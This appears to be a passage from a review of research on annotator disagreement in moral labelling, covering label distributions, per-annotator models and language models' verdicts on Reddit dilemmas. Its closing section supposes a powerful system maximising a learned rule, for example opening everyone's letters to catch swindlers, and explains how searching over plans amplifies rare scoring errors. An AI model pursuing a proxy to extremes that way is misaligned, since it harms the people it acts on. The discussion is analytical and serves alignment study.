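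*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes an early design of this kind, with one output per annotator on top of layers that all the annotators share. It matched or beat the models it was compared with on seven subjective tasks, and its uncertainty estimates followed human disagreement more closely. The paper also criticizes majority votes because they can give similar texts opposite labels. If two nearly identical stories each go to a different group of five people, drawn at random from a public in which 60% would say "acceptable", the two majorities will differ 43% of the time. When they differ, a program trained on them has to learn a distinction that no annotator made.

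*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and makes a prediction for each group. On subjective language tasks, this did better than either training on majority labels or modelling each annotator separately. The gain over modelling annotators separately makes sense if few of them have labelled enough items to reveal a personal pattern.

The cause of disagreement also affects which training method works. Uma and colleagues tried a method in which a program learns how confident to be on each item. It failed on tweets that annotators had judged for misogyny, but it cut cross-entropy from 0.467 to 0.395 on a dataset in which people judged whether a phrase referred to something the text had already mentioned. Raw agreement was 0.77 on both datasets, so equal agreement did not mean that the same method suited both. The difference in results may be partly due to dataset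 size, since the program had about 87,000 phrases to learn from and only 674 tweets.

### Whether programs are unsure where people disagree

In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) compared training on majority labels with training on label distributions. They used Hoover and colleagues' tweets, a similar set of 16,000 Reddit posts, and 9,000 arguments that annotators had labeled with the values behind them, such as honesty.

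The table gives results for RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify texts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The correlation measures how closely the program's uncertainty about a text follows the entropy of the annotators' answers.

| Texts | F1 against the majority label, trained on majority labels | F1 against the majority label, trained on distributions | Correlation with human disagreement, trained on majority labels | Correlation with human disagreement, trained on distributions |
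|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.639 | 0.634 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reddit posts | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Tweets | 0.828 | 0.821 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Training on label distributions lowered F1 very little and made the program's uncertainty somewhat more like people's. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, about the same as the 0.24 to 0.55 for image networks trained on single labels and tested on blurry photographs and faces. On this measure, moral themes do not look much harder to learn than pictures. The correlations might be higher with more annotators, because three to five people give only a rough idea of how divided the public is about a text.

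The method also has a drawback on the Reddit posts, where programs trained on distributions stayed unsure even when the annotators had agreed. Overconfidence about disputed cases is the more common fault, but a program that rates plain cruelty as disputed is also wrong about what people think.

Falk and Lapesa also trained a different model, Flan-T5, on every annotator's answer as a separate example. This method had worked well on CIFAR-10H, where an image network learned the spread of votes from single, conflicting answers. With Flan-T5 on moral labels, it nearly always did worse than the other methods. On the tweets, the correlation with human disagreement fell to zero and F1 fell to 0.46. This may be because of the model rather than the moral subject, since Flan-T5 had to write out its labels as text and the image network did not.

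Averages over annotators hide large differences between them. For the tweets, the F1 between the majority label and a single annotator's labels ranged from 0.49 to 0.75, so a program that reproduced the majority label perfectly would match some annotators' labels much better than others'.

A simpler aim is to predict only whether people will disagree. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) did this for the same collection of arguments in *Will Annotators Disagree?*. One argument is that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, the value of concern for everyone, and another to achievement and personal security. The researchers chose the eight most common values and four annotators who had labelled many of the same arguments. They counted a value as disputed for an argument unless all four agreed on whether it applied.

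Programs trained directly to spot disputed cases reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.80. The best was built on the language model Llama 3.1. Of the cases it flagged, 84% were disputed, and it found 76% of all disputed cases. The researchers also predicted each annotator's labels separately and checked whether the predictions differed. That gave an F1 of 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing.

It is odd for predictions based on real answers to do worse than guessing. When a program flags cases at random, the share of flagged cases that are really disputed equals the share of disputed cases overall. Random guessing scored 0.53 on this measure, so about half the cases must have been disputed. But the researchers balanced the data with paraphrases only for the direct method, so the two methods may have used different mixtures of disputed and undisputed cases, which may explain part of the gap.

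Counting a single dissenter as a dispute also mixes mistakes with real differences of opinion. If four people agreed about a value but each independently made a labeling mistake 10% of the time, at least one would make a mistake in 34% of cases. The program may therefore have partly learned which arguments are easy to misread.

### Modelling single annotators

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) report the most detailed test of predicting individuals' moral labels. They used Hoover and colleagues' tweets, for which they count 23 annotators, and trained a program for each of the five moral foundations. Each program predicts whether a given annotator will mark a given tweet with the foundation's virtue, its vice or neither.

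All versions start from BERT, which turns the tweet into 768 numbers. The plain version turns these into three scores and gives every annotator the same prediction. The second adds three adjustments per annotator, like Ann's and Ben's, or 69 numbers in all. The third gives each annotator a separate set of 771 numbers for turning BERT's output into a prediction, so two people can respond differently to the same wording. The table gives the plain version's score out of 100 for predicting individual answers, then the points each other version added. The scores average F1 over virtue, vice and neither, so the rare labels count as much as the common one.

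| Moral foundation | Same prediction for everyone | Gain from three adjustments per person | Gain from a separate set of numbers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |

Giving each person a separate set of numbers raised the average F1 score from 62.6 to 72.8, though the paper's introduction describes this as a gain in accuracy. Scores for authority and purity rose most. The annotators agreed less about authority, loyalty and purity than about care and fairness, and Ren and colleagues note that psychologists find less support for the first three among the public. The higher scores are good evidence that much of the disagreement over the tweets follows a pattern that a program can learn.

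The result is weaker evidence that the program learned anyone's moral perspective, which is how Ren and colleagues describe it. When they replaced the learned adjustments with a count of how often each annotator used each label, the program did about as well. Two annotators marked "neither" more than others did for both care and fairness, perhaps because they were cautious rather than less concerned about either. Different groups of annotators also labelled entirely different tweets, so an annotator's identity may reveal the likely topic, and certain themes are far more common in some topics. The further gain from giving each person a separate set of numbers is harder to explain by habit alone, but the researchers could not check what it represents without information about the annotators' politics or values.

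Ren and colleagues then tried to get a single label for each tweet by averaging the program's 23 predictions and choosing the most likely option. With three adjustments per person, the result matched the majority labels about as well as a program trained on those labels did. The version that predicted individuals best did substantially worse. It had to predict what people would say about topics they had never labelled, and its errors went into the average. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that many uses need a single label and that they have no good method for producing one.

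### Language models and verdicts on real dilemmas

Programs in those experiments had to identify the moral themes or values a text expresses. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested verdicts instead in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected posts from AITA, the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with the verdicts and reasons in the replies. Because language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, the researchers had a model retell each story and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

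Researchers collected as many verdicts on each dilemma from language models as people had given, then compared the shares that were "acceptable". If 60% of people said "acceptable" and a model said so every time, the gap would be 0.40. The average gap was 0.23 to 0.25 for three models from OpenAI and 0.22 for a panel of models from several companies. Giving the models an age and gender to imitate did not reduce the gap.

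The models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed. When people were split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

Two simple strategies help to interpret these numbers. Always giving the majority verdict produces a gap of about 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. Tossing a coin produces gaps of about 0.45 and 0.05. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over the levels of consensus, so both strategies would average about 0.25. The models estimated how people divide no better than that, or only slightly better. They may still predict the majority's verdict well, since a model that always matched the majority would also average about 0.25.

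Russo and colleagues then tried to reproduce the spread of views. They sorted the values in people's reasons into 60 kinds and counted how often each came up for each topic, such as family or work. Before each answer, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8. The ten most common values had made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' reasons, compared with 35.2% in people's reasons. The models' share fell to 51.3%.

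On the most divided dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5. This is hard to take at face value, because a program given the exact split and answering 32 times in those proportions would still miss by about 7 points on average, by chance. The overall figure of 8 points is more believable and more informative, because a coin toss could not achieve it. The method also needed counts of the values that people on this forum bring up, so it shows that models can use a description of a community's values, not that they can predict how the community divides without one. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, are also several generations old.

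### Predicting a split and acting on it

If the daughter asked whether she should read the letters, a program that perfectly predicted the answers of all ten annotators could predict that six people would approve and four would object, but those predictions would not determine what it should advise her.

When annotators disagree about a blurry photograph, their labels are still fairly easy to use in a decision. If 60% say "cat" and 40% say "dog", the shares roughly estimate how likely the animal is to be a cat, and anyone who has to act can weigh that chance against how bad each mistake would be. If 60% of annotators approve of an act, treating that share as a 60% chance that the act is acceptable requires assuming that annotators are somewhat reliable judges of a moral fact. A moral realist might accept that assumption, but someone who thinks moral claims express attitudes would say there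 is no such chance to estimate.

Keeping every annotator's answer lets researchers postpone deciding whose answers count, but somebody still has to decide. If all ten annotators count equally, "acceptable" wins six to four. If the dissenters count double, perhaps because they are older and more likely to have relatives read their post, "wrong" wins eight to six, even though the predictions haven't changed.

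Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that some people are better placed than others to judge certain questions. When labelling hate speech, members of a group that has had to resist a form of abuse may recognise it where others miss it, and a majority vote would discard their answers. But Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against treating everyone with a given background as an expert, because they think this knowledge comes from reflecting on and resisting the abuse with others. They therefore recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups.

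This helps most when the better-placed people know something that others have missed. A person who has worked with fraud victims may know how swindlers write to the elderly, and so how much danger the father is in. But that knowledge does not settle how much his privacy matters. Deciding that one group has the better view of privacy would itself be a moral judgment, and the four dissenters might dispute it.

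Fazelpour and Fleisher also reject the idea that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks, because experts differ about medical records too. It can also be unclear whose answer to trust about a photograph, as when an expert overruled the crowd on ferrets, but there the animal's features determine who was right. Where no fact settles the answer, as with toy guns, people lose little by following a convention, but those who follow a convention about reading other people's letters may have to act against their own moral view.

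A decision can follow the majority and still preserve the minority's view. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions. They suggest that AI systems could likewise give a decision along with the reasons against it. They also mention a language model that helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by drafting statements from what the members had written.

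A chatbot that reports a disagreement still has to choose how much space to give each side. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest presenting competing views evenly when they are equally justified, and in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus. A chatbot following this advice might give both sides of the letters case equal space, though more people are on one side, and barely mention a 5% minority that defends bullying. But it would have to judge which views are justified, and it can't do that by counting annotators.

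### Ordinary cases and hard optimisation

Matching people's labels is also limited evidence of what would happen if a powerful system pursued the learned concept as far as it could, because many different rules fit the same labels. The six people who accept the daughter's conduct put protecting her father ahead of his privacy. A program might learn from such answers that protection comes before privacy, and predict their verdicts on other family stories very well. But a system that tried to maximise protection by the same rule might open everybody's letters to catch every swindler, and most of the six would probably object. Stories about single families would not have revealed this difference between the program's rule and their views.

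Searching for the best option also makes rare errors matter more. Suppose a program rates 999 plans in every 1,000 correctly, but scores the remaining one, a bad plan, above every good plan. Someone who asks about a single plan gets a wrong answer 0.1% of the time. A system that generates 1,000 plans and carries out the highest-scoring one will choose a bad plan 63% of the time, and with 10,000 plans it will nearly always do so. Real errors would not all raise the scores of bad plans this much, but a search for high scores tends to select the ones that do.

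One of Zhang and Evans's most attack-resistant image programs lost about a third of its accuracy under attack, which its score on ordinary photographs would not have predicted.

Defenders of the comparison argument can reply that none of this depends on disagreement. Nearly everyone agrees about which pictures show dogs, yet searching for the picture that a program rates most dog-like can produce something no person would call a dog. If hard optimisation ruins a learned concept of unfairness, it may do so for the same reason, not because people dispute what is unfair.

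Designers can also limit the search. A system that picked at random among the plans it rated acceptable, instead of taking the highest-scoring one, would choose a bad plan about 0.2% of the time if half of all plans passed. But it would pass up the very best plans, which its owners might not want. The system could also stop and ask people whenever it predicted that they would disagree, and records of disagreement help with that prediction in a way that majority labels do not. With correlations like the 0.25 to 0.54 that Falk and Lapesa found, it would miss many disputed plans. An extensive search might also find plans on which the system wrongly predicts agreement.

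Programs have learned a good deal about which texts people find unfair or disloyal without anyone writing down a rule. That weakens Yudkowsky's worry that human values are too complex to give to a machine, since nobody has to list them first. His other claim, that value is fragile, concerns what happens when a system pushes a nearly correct copy of those values to extremes, and none of the four moral studies tested that.
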